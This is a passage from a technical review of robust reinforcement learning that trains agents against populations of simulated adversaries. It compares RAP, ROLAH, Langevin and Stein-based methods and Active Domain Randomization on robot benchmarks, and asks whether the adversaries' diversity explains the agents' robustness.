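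The disagreement between the two papers probably comes partly from what their agents share besides data. In the ensembles of Lin and colleagues, each agent calculates its own learning target from its own estimate of future rewards. In the main version of the method by Peng and colleagues, all five agents learn from the same estimate of how good each action was, which comes from the agent that collected the episode.

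Suppose two networks estimate the return of one action, both reduce the squared error (q − y)² for the same target y, and each estimate q can move freely. Under the local rule, the difference δ between the estimates follows dδ/dt = −2δ, so it decays to zero wherever the estimates started. If the networks have separate targets y₁ and y₂, the difference approaches y₁ − y₂ instead.

The critics in *UACER*, the networks that estimate the return, are in this situation because they all learn from one combined target. The paper reports that without noisy initialisation and a random mix of activation functions, the critics tend to converge toward similar updates. Its evidence is lower returns in some tasks, and it does not measure the distance between critics. *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) describes a similar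 problem in two earlier ensemble methods, whose networks can converge to the same weights or internal representation and so behave like a single network.

Collapse among critics is poor evidence that adversaries will collapse, because critics all estimate the same quantity and so must agree if they are accurate. Adversaries have no common target, and two of them can do equal harm by pushing in opposite directions.

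Shared network layers also make the members of a population more alike. Lin and colleagues measured the entropy of the agents' votes in four Atari games and found that it fell as the agents shared more layers. It also fell with fewer agents, but this is partly because the maximum possible entropy is lower with fewer voters, at log 2 (0.69) for two and log 10 (2.30) for ten. This doesn't affect the comparison of shared layers, which always used ten agents. As the votes became more alike, the individual agents improved and voting helped less.

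Sharing layers among the adversaries would save memory, and Vinitsky and colleagues stopped at eleven adversaries because their machines ran out of memory. But random initialisation could then create differences only in the separate layers, and each update to the shared layers would change every adversary at once. RAP avoids this by giving each adversary its own complete network.

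## What training without a diversity term has produced

Vinitsky and colleagues trained populations of adversaries on three simulated robots with RAP, and Dong and colleagues did so with a method that updates only the most harmful members. Both groups measured how well the trained agents coped with disturbances. Neither reports any distance between adversaries in actions, state visits or returns, so we can only infer the adversaries' diversity from the agents' robustness. Dong and colleagues later proposed a third method, which optimises a distribution over adversaries.

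### How Vinitsky and colleagues tested RAP

The robots were the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. For each robot, Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents with zero, one, three or five adversaries. They also trained agents by domain randomisation, which has no adversary and draws a new friction and mass at random for every episode. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds. Each run lasted 700 iterations of 100,000 simulated steps, and the adversaries had to share these 70 million steps.

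The return at the end of training is a poor guide to robustness, because it may be high only because the adversary was weak. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore tested the agents without adversaries, in simulators with altered physics. A validation set varied the mass of the robot's torso and the friction of all surfaces together. A held-out test set had eight friction settings for each robot, with some parts of the body or the floor at the highest friction in the range and the rest at the lowest.

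They used the validation set to choose the learning rate and one other setting separately for each number of adversaries. On Hopper the candidate learning rates were 0.0005 and 0.00005, so populations of different sizes may have learned at speeds that differ by a factor of ten. This could matter because, in the wind example, how fast the agent learned relative to the adversaries decided whether the adversaries spread out or merged.

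### Swapping adversaries between training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between runs to check whether the max-min guarantee held against adversaries an agent had not trained with. They made one cross-play matrix for agents trained with a single adversary and another for agents trained with three, with 20 episodes per cell.

In the single-adversary matrix, every agent did well against the adversary it had trained with (the diagonal) and very badly against the adversary from any other run. In the three-adversary matrix, the agents did well in almost every pairing. Vinitsky and colleagues concluded from this, in a workshop version of the paper, that random initialisation was "sufficient here to generate less exploitable agents".

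The single-adversary matrix shows that adversaries can differ. If an agent's return is high against one adversary and low against another, the two are far apart in the return metric. But they come from different runs, so each learned to attack a different agent, and that alone could have made them different. The members of a population all attack the same agent, so they might become alike.

The three-adversary matrix doesn't show whether they did. Each cell holds the agent's average return against all three adversaries from a run. An agent that gets 3,000 against two of them and 0 against the third averages 2,000, and so does an agent that gets 2,000 against three copies of one adversary. A separate column for each adversary would distinguish the two cases. This would need no new training, because Vinitsky and colleagues published all their trained policies. They estimated that retraining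 everything with the chosen settings would cost about $100.

Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the robust rows may also reflect weaker adversaries, since each adversary in a population of three gets a third of the training data. Playing the three-adversary agents against adversaries that trained alone would test this, but both matrices only pair agents with adversaries from populations of the same size. Vinitsky and colleagues instead point to the agents' better returns under altered physics. That is reasonable evidence that the agents became more robust in some way, but an agent can walk better on a slippery floor without being harder for a strong adversary to exploit.

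Results have been worse when the adversary was swapped for one from another method. In Kazari and Dán's StarCraft battles, for example, the RAP team had a low win rate against the EIR-MAPPO adversary.

### Returns on the held-out tests

The table gives the mean return over the eight held-out tests and ten training runs.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
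| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Hopper gained the most. Training against one adversary nearly doubled its return, and training against three adversaries more than tripled it. On the validation set, one adversary lowered the return slightly, from 1,182 to 1,094, while three raised it to 2,039. This supports Vinitsky and colleagues' claim that training against one adversary doesn't reliably help.

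The average for Hopper combines two very different groups of tests. The next table separates them, using results from Vinitsky and colleagues' appendix.

| Hopper tests | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, F, G | 420 | 1,166 | 2,192 | 2,148 | 1,608 |
| C, E, H | 557 | 497 | 603 | 590 | 1,683 |

The first group accounts for about 94% of the improvement from using three adversaries instead of one. In the second group, no form of adversarial training made much difference, and domain randomisation did almost three times as well as any of them.

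Foot friction probably explains the split. It is low in tests A, B, D and F, where the population helped, and high in C and E, where the population didn't help. G and H break the pattern, but the results list H before G, and if their labels were switched, foot friction would separate all eight tests. The tests would then amount to two conditions, a slippery foot and a grippy one, and the population would have prepared the robot only for the slippery one. The adversaries may all have found similar attacks. Adversaries of this type may also be unable to imitate a grippy foot, since they can only add a small amount to the agent's actions.

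In the first group, the gap of 1,026 between one adversary and three is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard deviations are around 580 and 690, and if they describe the spread over ten runs, the gap is more than three standard errors. The gap of 44 between three adversaries and five is far too small to interpret.

On Half-Cheetah, the population of five adversaries did best in seven of the eight tests. By the same rough calculation, its advantage over a single adversary is about two standard errors, while the advantage of three adversaries over one is less than one standard error. Results also varied more with populations. The standard deviation was below 400 in five of the eight tests with a single adversary, but above 1,000 in seven of the eight with three.

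Ant barely benefited from extra adversaries. Training against five adversaries raised its return by 10%, the same as training against one. The tests again fall into two groups. In four of them, the robot walks well however it was trained, and going from one adversary to three raised its return from 5,555 to 5,770. In the other four, it hardly moves forward, and the same change lowered its return from 850 to 773.

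One possible explanation for the Ant result, based on what Vinitsky and colleagues expected, is that the task has a single failure mode and the adversaries became identical. But the adversaries may equally have found several different attacks, none related to uneven friction. Returns under altered physics can't distinguish these cases, so Ant would be a good place to start measuring the distances between adversaries.

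Domain randomisation is a useful comparison because the designer ensures that training conditions vary. On Hopper and Ant it did better than any population of adversaries, although it had trained on the same ranges of friction and mass as the validation set. On Half-Cheetah it did much worse than training with no disturbance at all. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the agent had learned to do well at the lowest friction values at the expense of the others. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. Varied training conditions therefore don't guarantee robustness, because an agent that maximises its average return can still neglect some of them.

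### How many adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues also varied the number of adversaries from one to eleven, with ten runs for each number, but only on Hopper. The return on the held-out tests rose as the number increased to three, then tended to fall.

Vinitsky and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns because each adversary's share of the data shrinks, from about 33,000 steps per iteration with three adversaries to about 9,000 with eleven. An undertrained adversary has weaknesses that the agent may learn to exploit instead of becoming more robust. They say that they have not shown this to be the cause. Giving every adversary 33,000 steps per iteration, regardless of population size, would test it, although a population of eleven would then need almost four times as much simulation.

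Duplication could also explain why the improvement stopped. If Hopper has only two or three attacks worth learning, a fourth adversary can only repeat one of them while taking data from the others. The experiment doesn't distinguish duplicates from undertrained adversaries, since both lead to a curve that rises and then falls. Measuring the effective number of adversaries at each population size would help distinguish them. If it kept rising up to eleven, a shortage of data would be the more likely cause, but if it levelled off at three, duplication would be.

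Five adversaries did better than three on Half-Cheetah, and the difference between three and five on Hopper is well within the noise, so three shouldn't be taken as a general recommendation.

### What RAP's experiments leave open

Training against a population of adversaries instead of one changes several things at once. The members start from different weights, each receives less data, and the agent faces each one in only some of its episodes. We can't tell from the better returns which of these changes mattered.

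Two controls would help show why RAP works. The first would start all the adversaries from the same weights, so that only the noise in their episodes could make them differ. If the agent became just as robust, RAP would not need random initialisation to work. Vinitsky and colleagues mention both sources of difference but always use them together.

The second control comes from a question at the end of the paper by Vinitsky and colleagues, who ask whether the benefit would disappear if a single adversary could represent a mixed strategy, for example by receiving a random input. The adversary could get a random number at the start of each episode and keep it until the end. It could then learn to blow from the north when the number is positive and from the south when it is negative. It would need only one network, which would learn from all the data. If an agent trained this way matched RAP,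 the advantage of a population would lie in having a mixed strategy, and separate networks would be just one way to get it.

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) make the opposite kind of inference for two-player games. Earlier defences made agents robust to one particular opponent but left them vulnerable to new ones, and Czempin and Gleave conjecture that the training opponents were not diverse enough. In both cases, opponent diversity is a hypothesis about why an agent turned out robust or fragile.

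### Updating only the worst adversaries

Dong and colleagues call their method ROLAH, for robust reinforcement learning with adversarial herds. It has m adversaries, of which k matter at any moment. In the experiments m was 10 and k was 3. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Run the current agent against all m adversaries and estimate its return against each.
2. Update the k adversaries that left the agent with the lowest returns, and leave the others unchanged.
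3. Run the agent against all m adversaries again, since the updates may have changed the ranking.
4. Collect episodes with the k that are now the most harmful, and update the agent on all of these episodes together.

The adversaries apply forces to chosen points on the robot's body, as Pinto and colleagues' did, whereas those in RAP alter the agent's actions. Dong and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the updates, then repeated the experiments with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the newer, related method used in RAP.

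To test a finished agent, they froze it and trained a new adversary to lower its return. They repeated this with ten random seeds. A new adversary is a more demanding test than a swap because it may find weaknesses that the training adversaries missed. But it can get stuck in a local optimum, so the agent's true worst-case return may be lower than the measured returns.

The table gives the normalised returns under these attacks. Dong and colleagues trained their version of RAP with ten adversaries as well.

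| Robot and update method | One adversary | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.007 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |
| Half-Cheetah, TRPO | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.36 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Walker, TRPO | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.68 ± 0.23 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 ± 0.009 | 0.68 ± 0.17 | 0.87 ± 0.24 |
| Half-Cheetah, PPO | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.28 ± 0.39 | 0.51 ± 0.43 |
| Walker, PPO | 0.51 ± 0.16 | 0.53 ± 0.24 | 0.71 ± 0.37 |

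ROLAH did better than RAP in all six comparisons and better than a single adversary in five. Some of the differences are uncertain. On Half-Cheetah with PPO, for example, ROLAH's lead of 0.23 over RAP is little more than one standard error if the spread is over ten runs.

The RAP column matters more for diversity. Training against ten separately initialised adversaries was clearly better than training against one in only one of the six comparisons (Hopper with TRPO), and it was clearly worse on Hopper with PPO. On Walker with TRPO, the RAP agent scored only 0.43 without disturbances, about half the score of the agent trained against a single adversary. Training against a population of randomly initialised adversaries therefore does not reliably make an agent more robust than training against one.

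This isn't a strict replication of Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, because it used a different type of adversary, ten adversaries instead of three or five, and a batch size of 4,000 instead of 100,000. Vinitsky and colleagues saw the benefit shrink in populations larger than three, and they suspected that applying forces to well-chosen points of the body might make a single adversary more useful than it was in their tests.

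### The ablation that updates every member

Dong and colleagues also trained a version of ROLAH that updates all ten adversaries in each iteration, but only on Hopper with TRPO. The first and third columns repeat the results for RAP and standard ROLAH.

| Test condition | RAP | ROLAH, all ten updated | ROLAH, worst three updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.84 | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |
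| Random noise on actions | 0.80 | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.006 |
| New trained attacker | 0.70 ± 0.007 | 0.63 ± 0.22 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |

Updating all the adversaries removed ROLAH's entire advantage over RAP. This fits poorly with Dong and colleagues' explanation that ROLAH beats RAP because RAP's agent averages over all the adversaries and gives too little weight to the worst. As they describe the variant, only the adversary updates change, so its agent still trains on the worst three, yet it did no better than an agent that averaged over all ten. On Hopper, at least, the benefit seems to come from leaving most of the adversaries unchanged.

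The agent from the update-all version also did badly against the worst adversary in its own population. This surprised Dong and colleagues, because an agent normally learns to resist an attack it has faced throughout training. One possible reason is that the worst three of ten fully trained adversaries are too strong for an agent that is still learning, so it never finds a way of walking that works.

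### What the unchanged members contribute

An adversary that ROLAH never selects keeps its initial weights, so the initial differences between such adversaries never change. This is a weak form of diversity, because the unselected adversaries are by definition the least harmful, and if their networks start with small output weights, all seven barely push the robot and so behave almost identically.

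They may still be useful as a reserve, and the wind example shows how. Three winds start at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the agent starts at θ = 0 and learns a tenth as fast as the winds. Here k = 1, and the agent's loss is still (θ + φ)².

If every wind follows its gradient, all three end at 1, with none blowing from the other side, and the agent approaches θ = −1, as happened with two winds and a slow agent.

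If only the most harmful wind moves, the one at 0.3 goes to 1 and the other two stay put. The agent starts to cancel the strong wind, but once θ falls below −0.55, the wind at 0.1 does more harm because the agent overcorrects for it. ROLAH then selects this wind, which moves to −1 because reversing adds the most harm. The agent returns to near θ = 0, where its worst-case cost is 1. The third wind stays at 0.2 throughout.

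The first wind helped because it had not yet settled on one side when the agent overreacted to the other. The initial difference between 0.1 and 0.3 was not the reason, since the result would have been much the same if the first wind had started at 0.29. An adversary that ROLAH selected earlier and then dropped can help in a similar way, because it preserves an attack that worked on a previous version of the agent, much like a snapshot in fictitious self-play.

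The seven adversaries in reserve are useless if the agent never becomes vulnerable to them. If they barely push, a robot that counters strong pushes but still walks well without them will do well against all seven. ROLAH would then keep selecting the same three, and its population of ten would in effect be a population of three. That might be an advantage, since three was the best number for RAP on Hopper, but the advantage would not come from preserving diversity.

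A log of the three adversaries selected in each iteration, and of how far each adversary has moved from its starting weights, would show which of these happened. If seven adversaries never moved, the reserve played no part. If the selection kept returning to adversaries that had been idle for a while, the reserve probably did play a part. Selection that changed at random between iterations would suggest that all ten are about equally harmful and that noise in the estimated returns decides the ranking. Dong and colleagues report only the agents' returns for both versions, so the ablation shows that selective updates helped on one robot, but not why.

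### A distribution over adversaries

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, return to two problems that ROLAH was meant to address. One is over-optimism, where an agent seems robust because its adversary failed to find the worst attack. The other is over-pessimism, where the agent gives up performance to guard against conditions that would never occur. Dong and colleagues observe that these errors don't cancel out, even though they push in opposite directions. For example, a robot could learn to crouch because its adversary keeps applying an impossible force, and still fall on a slippery floor that the adversary never tried.

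Dong and colleagues use variational optimisation to search for the worst-case distribution over adversaries instead of a single worst adversary. Variational optimisation adjusts the parameters of a probability distribution, such as its centre and width, so that samples from it do well on average. The agent then maximises a lower quantile of its return under the worst-case distribution. They report that the method gives better robustness than existing methods, and that a simplified version needs less computation and loses little performance. In their abstract, they make claims about the agent's robustness but not about how much the adversaries differ.

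Optimising a distribution over adversaries doesn't by itself guarantee variety. For a fixed agent, putting all the probability on the worst adversary always minimises the average return, just as n copies of that adversary do in RAP.

Whether a distribution narrows in practice depends on the curvature of the cost, as it did for two nearby adversaries. Suppose the wind has a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and ignore the bounds. The average of (θ + φ)² is then

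(θ + μ)² + σ²,

so the adversary does more harm by widening the distribution. If the cost is 1 − 4(φ − 0.5)² instead, with a peak at φ = 0.5, the average is

1 − 4(μ − 0.5)² − 4σ²,

and the adversary does best by shrinking σ to zero. To stop this, a designer could fix σ or add a reward for width.

### What a lower quantile changes for the agent

The α-quantile of the return is the value that the agent's return falls to or below in a share α of episodes. Maximising it for a small α prioritises the agent's return in its bad episodes. In the table of gaits from the beginning, leaning north earns 10 in a north wind and 0 in a south wind, while walking carefully always earns 7. If the wind comes from the north in 80% of episodes, leaning north has the higher average, 8. But the 10% quantile is 0 for leaning north and 7 for walking carefully, so an agent that maximises this quantile walks carefully.

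The choice of α sets how rare an attack can be before the agent ignores it. If the south wind blows in only 5% of episodes, the 10% quantile for leaning north is 10, and the agent leans north again.

Unlike the average over the worst k adversaries in ROLAH, a quantile doesn't depend on how low the returns below it are. Suppose one agent's three lowest returns against ten adversaries are 0, 1 and 5, and another's are 4, 4 and 5. The 30% quantile is 5 for both, but the average over the worst three is 2 for the first agent and 4.3 for the second.

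In a population without a diversity term, maximising a quantile of the return helps mainly by making the proportions of the adversaries less important. With winds of 1, 1 and −1, an agent that minimises its average cost has a worst-case cost of 1.78. Each wind accounts for a third of the episodes, so an agent that maximises the 25% quantile of its return (the negative of the cost) is optimising against only the most harmful of the three. It therefore chooses θ = 0 and has a worst-case cost of 1. This works only because one of the winds blows in the opposite direction. With three winds of 1, the agent chooses θ = −1 whichever quantile it maximises, and its worst-case cost is 4.

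## Noise and repulsion in particle methods

A distribution with only a centre and a width, like the one in the variational example, can't describe an adversary that blows hard from the north in some episodes and hard from the south in the rest. Two particles, one at each extreme, can represent both behaviours. But particles that follow only the gradient may all end up in the same place, so some methods add random noise to the update, some add a force that pushes the particles apart, and some also adjust how often the agent meets each particle.

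### Entropy and temperature

Noise and repulsion both come from the same change to the adversary's objective. For a fixed agent θ, the adversary now chooses its distribution q to solve

min over q of E[R(θ, φ)] − τH(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of q and the temperature τ sets how much the spread is worth. Without the entropy term, the best q puts all its probability on the worst adversary. With it, the solution is

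q(φ) ∝ exp(−R(θ, φ)/τ),

so every adversary keeps some probability, and more harmful ones get more.

Suppose there are only two adversaries, which leave the agent with returns of 0 and 1. The more harmful one gets 52% of the probability if τ is 10, 73% if τ is 1, and 99.995% if τ is 0.1.

If φ is continuous, the width of a peak matters as well as its height. If two attacks have the same returns of 0 and 1, but the milder one works over a range of parameters five times as wide, the milder attack gets about 65% of the probability at τ = 1. With ten parameters, it gets 99.7% even if its peak is only twice as wide in each. In a network with thousands of weights, entropy can therefore favour attacks that are easy to reach over the most harmful ones.

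When both players have an entropy term, the game becomes

max over p of min over q of E[R(θ, φ)] + τH(p) − τH(q).

In the solution for the wind example with cost (θ + φ)², the winds have a density proportional to exp(φ²/τ) between −1 and 1, and the agent's counterforce has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ/2. Half of the winds blow from each side at every temperature τ. At τ = 1, 37% of the winds have less than half of the permitted strength, but at τ = 0.1 only about 0.1% do. Lowering the temperature brings the solution closer to the equilibrium of the original game, where the wind is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

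### Langevin training

Langevin dynamics samples from such a distribution by adding noise to ordinary gradient steps. Kamalaruban and colleagues update the adversary by

φ ← φ − η∇R(θ, φ) + √(2η)·ε·ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The agent's update has a plus sign before the gradient. If the agent stays fixed and the steps are small, the adversary's long-run distribution is proportional to exp(−R/ε²), so the temperature τ in the objective above equals ε². (The paper calls ε itself the temperature.)

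Noise spreads a population without coordinating its members. Each particle becomes an independent sample from q, so particles can coincide. With the two attacks above at τ = 1, all five members of a population choose the same attack 21% of the time.

Reaching the long-run distribution can also take a very long time. The time a particle takes to cross from one peak to another grows roughly like exp(depth/τ), where depth is the amount of harm it must give up on the way. For a depth of 5, this factor is about 150 at τ = 1 and 22,000 at τ = 0.5. At low temperatures, each particle therefore stays near the first peak it reaches, and the noise only makes it jitter there.

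The practical algorithm doesn't keep a population at all. It stores one agent and one adversary, and each round works as follows:

1. Copy the current agent and adversary.
2. Take K noisy gradient steps with each copy, while its opponent stays as it was at the start of the round.
3. Keep a running average of each copy's network weights, in which the newest weights count for a share β.
4. Replace the agent and the adversary by a mixture of the old weights, with share 1 − β, and the running average, with share β.

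The average represents the whole distribution. If a chain visited the winds 1 and −1 equally often, its average would be 0, or no wind. In practice, a chain will rarely cross between distant peaks within one round, so the average will usually lie near one peak. In either case, the agent faces only one adversary at a time, and all the variety comes from changes over time.

In the robot experiments, β is 0.9, and K starts at 1, rises to 2 only after about 69,000 updates, and reaches its maximum of 15 after about 271,000. While K is 1, the new weights are a weighted average of the old weights (19%) and the result of one noisy step (81%), which is the same as taking a slightly shorter noisy step.

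The noise is also small. Kamalaruban and colleagues chose the starting value of ε for each robot from four options between 0.00001 and 0.01, and reduced it steadily during training, to 0.7% of its starting value after 100,000 updates. Even the largest option corresponds to a temperature of 0.0001. A chain that ran long enough at that temperature would almost never leave the most harmful attack.

### Results of Langevin training

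Kamalaruban and colleagues used the blending model, in which the robot carries out 90% of the agent's action and 10% of the adversary's. They trained on eight MuJoCo tasks with five random seeds each, then changed the robots' masses and friction and tested the agents without an adversary. The Langevin agents performed better under these changes than agents trained with plain gradient steps or with Extra-Adam, which calculates each gradient at a look-ahead point. They also did better on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' earlier training had failed.

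The comparison slightly favours the Langevin method because it had more settings to tune. The researchers tried 24 combinations of its two noise settings, and six values of a single setting for each of the other methods.

The method also worked without an adversary, which is a more serious problem for any claim about adversaries. When Kamalaruban and colleagues removed the adversary, set K to 1 and trained the agent alone with noisy steps, they reported a significant improvement over both the robust and the non-robust baselines. The noise in the agent's own weights may therefore explain much of the benefit. A run with noise in only the adversary's updates would test whether varied adversaries add anything, but the paper reports neither such a run nor a measure of how much the adversaries varied.

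The paper's theory concerns a different advantage of noise, which frees players from points where both gradients are zero. One example has the return R = θ²φ² − θφ. The equilibrium is at θ = φ = 0, but both gradients also vanish wherever θφ = 0.5. Players that start with a product above 0.5 and follow the exact gradient end up on this curve and stay there. With noise, they move towards the equilibrium on average. For θ = φ ≈ 0.71, a step size of 0.1 and ε = 1, the expected product falls from 0.5 to 0.4904 in two steps. Kamalaruban and colleagues say they intend the examples to show a more stable way of training. They leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal than a pure one.

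### When noisy particles converge

Convergence proofs for noisy particles usually treat each player as a continuous distribution, which corresponds to infinitely many particles. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (2024) proves that the two distributions approach the equilibrium of the entropy-regularised game exponentially fast if the game is strongly convex for one player and strongly concave for the other. With finitely many particles, the result has a bias that doesn't scale with the number of particles in continuous time. Discrete steps add a second bias term that depends on the step size and the number of particles.

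The strong concavity assumption rules out the situation in which diversity matters most. It means that each agent has a single worst adversary and that the cost curves downwards around it in every direction, so noisy adversaries only stay scattered around that point. The wind example violates the assumption because its cost curves upwards.

Other results allow more general games but restrict the dynamics or the starting point. According to Wang and Chizat, earlier proofs for the entropy-regularised game had the two players adapt on different timescales. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) proves exponential convergence at a fixed temperature for players that follow a discounted average of past gradients. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (2026) proves that, under the ordinary dynamics,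 distributions that start close to the equilibrium converge to it exponentially fast. But *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow* (2026) reports solutions that keep oscillating, so noise doesn't reliably stop the two players from cycling.

### The Stein update

Stein variational gradient descent approximates the same kind of distribution without random noise. Its particles move by a fixed rule that includes a force between them. Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Stein Variational Policy Gradient*, used it to train a group of agents. For adversaries, let J(φ) be the return that the adversary itself earns, which is −R(θ, φ). Particle i then moves in the direction

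Δφᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ [(1/τ) k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ∇J(φⱼ) + (2/h)(φᵢ − φⱼ) k(φⱼ, φᵢ)],

where k(φⱼ, φᵢ) = exp(−‖φⱼ − φᵢ‖²/h) measures how similar the weights of two particles are. (This leaves out an optional term for prior knowledge, which Liu and colleagues didn't use.)

The part with ∇J is a shared gradient, which moves each particle along a weighted sum of all the particles' gradients, with nearer particles weighted more. The other part is the repulsion, which points from φⱼ to φᵢ and so pushes particle i away from particle j. Liu and colleagues set h to the squared median distance between particles, divided by log(n + 1).

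One step for two particles on a line shows how the parts interact. The particles start at 0 and 1, and J(φ) = 2φ − φ²/2, which peaks at φ = 2. The slopes of J at the two particles are 2 and 1. The median distance is 1, so h is 1/log 3, or about 0.91, and the similarity of the two particles is 1/3.

| Temperature | Particle | Shared gradient | Repulsion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At 0 | 1.17 | −0.37 | 0.80 |
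| 1 | At 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| 10 | At 0 | 0.12 | −0.37 | −0.25 |
| 10 | At 1 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

For τ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the particles move to 0.08 and 1.12. Both get closer to the peak, but the gap between them grows from 1 to 1.04. Without the repulsion, the gap would shrink to 0.97. For τ = 10, the repulsion is stronger than the gradient, so the particle at 0 moves away from the peak.

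Particles need different starting points even with repulsion. If two particles in a larger population coincide, φᵢ − φⱼ is zero, so they don't repel each other. They also receive the same weighted sum of gradients, including the same sampling errors, so they stay together. In RAP, by contrast, two identical adversaries would drift apart because each learns from its own episodes.

The repulsive force also weakens at long range. With the 16 particles that Liu and colleagues used, two particles at the median distance m repel each other with a strength proportional to 1/m. They found that a temperature of 10 worked best. At 100, the repulsion was too strong for the policies to become good. At low temperatures, the policies' weights moved so far apart that, according to them, neither sharing nor repulsion had much effect.

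The rule for h makes this doubtful for sharing gradients. At the median distance, the similarity is 1/(n + 1), or 1/17 here, however large that distance is. In networks with thousands of weights, most random pairs are about equally far apart, so the gradients of the 15 other policies have a combined weight of about 15/17, compared with 1 for the policy's own gradient. Almost half of the total weight would then go to gradients from networks whose hidden units may play entirely different roles.

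### Comparison with independent training

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of training agents on four simple control tasks, using the same amount of simulation for each. They trained 16 agents with the Stein update, 16 agents independently, or one agent on all the data. On the two easy tasks, nearly every method succeeded within about 20 iterations. The next table gives the best test returns on the two harder tasks. In the table, A2C and REINFORCE are two standard ways of estimating the policy gradient.

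| Task and gradient estimate | One agent | Best of 16 independent agents | Best of 16 Stein agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up, A2C | 309 | 420 | 437 |
| Cartpole swing-up, REINFORCE | 233 | 391 | 427 |
| Double pendulum, A2C | −939 | −257 | −245 |
| Double pendulum, REINFORCE | −892 | −797 | −320 |

The best independent agent came close to the best Stein agent in three of the four rows. The difference was bigger further down the ranking, because many Stein agents did well but only the very best independent agents did.

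To see whether the good policies were copies of one another, Liu and colleagues ran the best four from each group for 100 episodes each. They then plotted the states the policies visited, using t-SNE to reduce four dimensions to two. The four Stein policies tended to visit different regions. Three of the four independent policies looked quite similar, and the other, which was the best, resembled one of the Stein policies.

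This is weak evidence that random starts alone can leave policies alike. The plot leaves out 12 of the 16 policies in each group. The three similar policies also earned much less than the best one, so they may look alike because they failed to learn the task in the same way. Liu and colleagues warn that the projection can create artefacts, but they don't plot repeated batches from one policy, which would show how much these artefacts matter.

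The policies were also agents learning a fixed task, with no adversary involved. Adversaries train against an agent that responds to them, and its responses can drive the adversaries apart, as happened with the winds. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether separately initialised adversaries would merge.

### Active Domain Randomization

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, applied the Stein update to the choice of training environments. Instead of drawing the physical parameters uniformly, their method, ADR, learns where to draw them:

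1. Each particle is a small policy network that takes the current parameters, such as friction, as its input and outputs a change to them. The resulting parameters are its proposal.
2. Run the agent in every proposed environment and also in a reference environment with default parameters.
3. Give each trajectory from a proposed environment to a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether the trajectory came from a proposed environment or the reference one.
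4. Reward the particle with the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct answer.
5. Train the agent on the proposed environments only, move the particles by the Stein update, and train the discriminator on the new trajectories.

The particle gets the highest possible reward, 0, when the discriminator identifies the environment with certainty, and log 0.5, or about −0.69, when the discriminator does no better than chance. As the agent learns to behave in a proposed environment as it does in the reference one, the reward falls, which gives the particle an incentive to propose other environments.

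A particle in ADR is an adversary only in a loose sense, because its reward isn't based on the agent's low return. An environment in which the agent takes a different but equally good route also gets a high reward. Mehta and colleagues chose this design because they regard zero-sum training as less stable.

The particles' choices were examined most closely in a task where the agent has to land a spacecraft softly. The only parameter was the strength of the main engine, from 8 to 20, and weaker engines made the task harder. For the first 650,000 steps, the ten particles proposed all strengths about equally often. Between 650,000 and 800,000 steps they proposed strong engines more often, and once the agent had mastered those, they shifted to weak ones. The variety came partly from the particles moving between regions over time, similar to the variety in a sequence of adversary snapshots.

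In a second task, a robot arm pushes a puck, and the parameters are the puck's friction and damping. In only a quarter of the training environments does the puck keep sliding after a push, which makes it harder to control. The particles proposed the hardest of these more often than the easier ones. The agent did better than one trained with uniform draws in all but one of the regions tested, most of which lay outside the training range. On two real robot tasks, the ADR agents did as well or better, and their results varied less.

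These results support concentrating on difficult environments more than they support spreading out. Uniform draws already cover the whole range, and they did worse. In the landing task, an agent trained only on engine strengths from 8 to 11, a narrow range the researchers picked by hand, also did better over the full range than one trained with uniform draws. Mehta and colleagues didn't run ADR without the repulsion, so the repulsion's contribution is unknown.

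Other parts of ADR also create variety. Every 50 steps, each particle restarts from uniformly random parameters. It can change a parameter by at most 5% of that parameter's range per step, so it needs at least 20 steps to cross the range. Many of its proposals therefore lie close to a random starting point. Each particle also samples its changes from a learned distribution.

None of this stopped the particles from concentrating harmfully in an early version of the landing task, where the engine strength could go down to 6. Below about 8, the spacecraft almost always hit the ground too fast, whatever the agent did. Such crashes are easy to distinguish from normal landings, and the agent can't learn to avoid them, so the particles' reward never falls. The particles crowded into the weak end of the range, and the agent learned a useless policy. After Mehta and colleagues raised the lower limit,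 the proposals were spread much more evenly.

### Changing positions and probabilities

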